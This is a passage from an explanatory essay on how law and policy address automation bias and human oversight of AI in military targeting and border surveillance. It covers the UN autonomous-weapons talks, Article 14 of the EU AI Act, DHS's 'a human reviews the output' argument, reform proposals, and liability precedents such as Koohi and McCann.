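They reached consensus but still disagreed about what the words required. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey declares that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) had wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". It welcomed a reference to "applicable international law", which it reads as including human rights law. That reading matters for borders because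 the treaty itself deals with armed conflict.

States met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reports by the Guardian and the Associated Press, says more than 100 states favoured a new treaty. Decisions required consensus, but Russia obstructed the talks and the United States did not support binding rules. The conference agreed only to continue work until 2028 on a possible instrument, without committing to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called this a significant step.

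A binding treaty on these lines would have changed little for most border surveillance. The treaty talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so they don't cover a system that waits for an operator's approval, even if the operator rarely refuses. However, Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, regards automation bias as a threat to meaningful human control.

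### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, unlike the declaration and the UN draft. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

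The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army and a border police force share a camera network, the Act still applies to the police use. Its list of high-risk uses includes border-control systems that detect, recognise or identify people, and systems that assess the risk a traveller poses. Software that picks out walkers near a fence, as BorderForce would, is therefore likely to count as high-risk. Software that only classifies drones and birds may not, because the entry on detection concerns people.

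These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for border systems in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review (July 2026).

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness of automation bias is enough. The awareness duty falls on the system's maker, but over-reliance occurs in the border agency's watch room. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. A maker could therefore satisfy the article with a warning and a page in the manual, and the agency could meet its duty while giving one competent person 32 cameras to watch.

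Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a machine requires knowing the right answer. Investigators can often establish whether an object was a goose, but they may never learn whether a traveller flagged by the software as a security risk was one. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias, which would at least give inspectors a benchmark for assessing a watch room.

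The Act also exempts a system on the high-risk list from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Makers can therefore argue that their software only informs a human, who makes the decision.

### "A human reviews the output" as a legal argument

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) already uses a similar argument. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets safeguards for "high-impact" AI in civilian agencies. These safeguards include an impact assessment, adequate training, a way for affected people to appeal and a chance for the public to comment. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety.

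DHS says in its public AI inventory that several of its tools do not meet this definition, although the memorandum presumes that such tools meet it. One is the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, made by the arms company Anduril, which detects moving objects, identifies those likely to be people and alerts border agents. According to DHS, the tower "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect".

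Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, disputes this. She works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that often opposes the Trump administration in court. She argues that the tower, unlike binoculars, selects what to flag, and that because agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, its alerts determine where armed officers go. She adds that once people have seen an AI's output, their judgement is never fully independent.

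DHS has a better case than its one-line explanation suggests. Agents have investigated movement detected by buried seismic sensors for decades, and nobody calls those sensors decision-makers. An agent who gets an alert from a tower can check the image before leaving and can see on arrival whether the tower mistook a cow for a person. Any arrest depends on what the agent finds there.

But this argument covers only the decision to arrest, not the earlier decision on where to send agents. Suppose a tower observes 10,000 objects and raises 200 alerts. Agents look at the images, go out to 180 of them and never examine the other 9,800 objects. Human review has changed 20 decisions, all from sending agents to not sending them. The alert is almost the only basis for deciding where to send agents, although it is one of several for an arrest. The memorandum's wording, "a principal basis", allows more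 than one, so the agent's own judgement does not by itself take the tower out of the definition.

The remaining question is whether being stopped by armed agents is a significant effect when no arrest follows. Froude thinks an encounter alone can be significant for a migrant. The question matters just as much in practice to a farm worker whom a tower flags every week, because the safeguards would include a way to appeal. DHS could strengthen its argument by publishing how often agents reject an alert after seeing the image. It would lose little by conceding the point, since the memorandum lets an agency's chief AI officer waive any of the safeguards.

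### Four views of what the rules should add

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. Under their proposal, a named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated or recommended a target, operators would carefully review each such target at every stage, and lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare". They argue that a system that selects what a commander sees shapes the commander's decision. Their main concern is large language models that write target lists, but the red symbol shapes the river operator's decision in the same way.

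Defenders of the present rules can answer that the law of war already binds whoever approves a strike, whatever software they used. The proposed review could also become a formality. Even at only five minutes per stage, reviewing 200 targets at four stages each would take about 67 hours. Without enough staff for that, reviewers would sign off on each stage with little scrutiny.

CSIS also wants a broader directive, but so that the United States can develop the software that directs drones faster and evaluate it properly. Its analysts regard this software as the real weapon and want the Pentagon to define it as one. Their definition covers software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, but not software that waits for approval, the gap that worries Rosen and Anderson-Samways. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*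 favours tightening the existing terms.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that Congress require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a document listing its training data and their gaps, the conditions in which testers validated it, its known failures and the uses it is unsuitable for. The group cites Maven, whose image recognition was trained on data from the Middle East and was of little use in Ukraine until engineers added local images. The proposal fits the evidence on classifiers well, because operators cannot tell from a confident label that the data differ from those the system was trained on.

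Certification can go out of date because a certificate describes one version in tested conditions, and software changes every few months. In his memo, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the equipment. Delay is a risk at the border because a post without a working sensor also misses drones. Certification could still cover error rates in stated conditions, with a shorter retest after each update.

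The group's other proposal is less convincing. It would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon fires, on the grounds that people need about three seconds to grasp a situation at all and keep gaining understanding up to about seven. But a camera that takes eight seconds to turn and focus would not show a picture within those five seconds. The proposal also exempts time-critical defensive systems, which would probably include Patriot, although the Patriot shootdowns are among the group's main examples. The group acknowledges that five seconds is only a precondition for oversight.

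The international lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo start from the duty to take precautions. They argue that software that speeds up targeting can leave people too little time to verify targets, even if a person formally approves each one. They also argue that the long debate on autonomous weapons has drawn attention away from this problem. If three officers divide the targets among them over an eight-hour shift, they can spend 30 minutes on each of 48 possible targets, but only three minutes on each of 480.

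Faster analysis could also support precautions, for instance by estimating civilian harm sooner and leaving more time for checks. Slow human staffs make mistakes too. Humanitarian law sets no minimum time per target, but it also doesn't require a commander to attack every target on a list. If verifying a target takes 30 minutes and is feasible, the lawful choice for a commander with 480 targets is to attack fewer of them or wait. Dorsey and Bo's argument therefore applies most strongly to whoever sets the pace of attacks.

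Others think that training and existing command responsibility are largely sufficient. NSPM-11 moves in this direction by placing accountability in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators, as Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The best argument for this view is in Kahn's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025). She points out that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it more safely, yet the pilots remain responsible. Armed forces can order their people to train and follow procedures, and they already assign blame when a ship runs aground. Kahn does not think training is enough by itself, and also wants systems and organisations designed with automation bias in mind.

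The comparison with ships and aircraft works only where errors are visible. A captain knows when the ship has run aground, but a border commander may never learn that an operator dismissed a real alert. Catapult launches are also nearly identical, while a classifier may have to identify an object absent from its training data. Command responsibility would give commanders a stronger reason to act if they had to measure errors they would otherwise miss.

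### Who answers when the operator followed approved advice

If an operator follows procedure with a system the army has approved, and someone dies because the system's label was wrong, the operator is unlikely to be convicted of a crime. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, which an honest mistake usually lacks. Military discipline has a lower standard and can punish carelessness, so whether the operator is disciplined depends on what evidence they could have checked.

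Commanders are responsible in two senses that debates often confuse. In international criminal law, command responsibility means liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, so it does not apply if the operator committed no crime. In the ordinary military sense, commanders are accountable for everything their unit does and can lose their post for it. This accountability can extend to decisions about staffing, alert thresholds and pace, although inquiries tend to concentrate on the last few minutes before an incident. After the Patriot shootdown of the F-18, for example, the Army board blamed the tactical director, although more senior officials had chosen years earlier to rely on automatic mode.

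Officials who approve equipment are further from the consequences than the people who operate it. Under Hegseth's counter-drone memo, an official who rejects a request must give a signed explanation, but ExecutiveGov's account of the memo mentions no such duty for approvals. An official who doubts a classifier therefore has a personal reason to approve it anyway.

Makers of military equipment have strong legal protection in the United States. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the government and companies that helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in Koohi v. United States (1992). US law bars suits over the military's wartime combat activities, and the court applied the same principle to the companies. In 1996 the US government agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

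In peacetime Europe, the state can be liable even when the person who fired did nothing wrong. In 1988, British soldiers supporting the police in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish armed group. Their superiors had told them that the three had planted a car bomb and could set it off by remote control, but the suspects were unarmed and the car contained no bomb. In McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed, with good reason, what they had been told. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

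The soldiers in Gibraltar were given an uncertain assessment as fact, much as the operator by the river sees "drone, priority 1" instead of a 70% score. If the operator had fired and the object had been a paraglider, a court following McCann could excuse the operator but hold the state responsible because the screen did not show the uncertainty.
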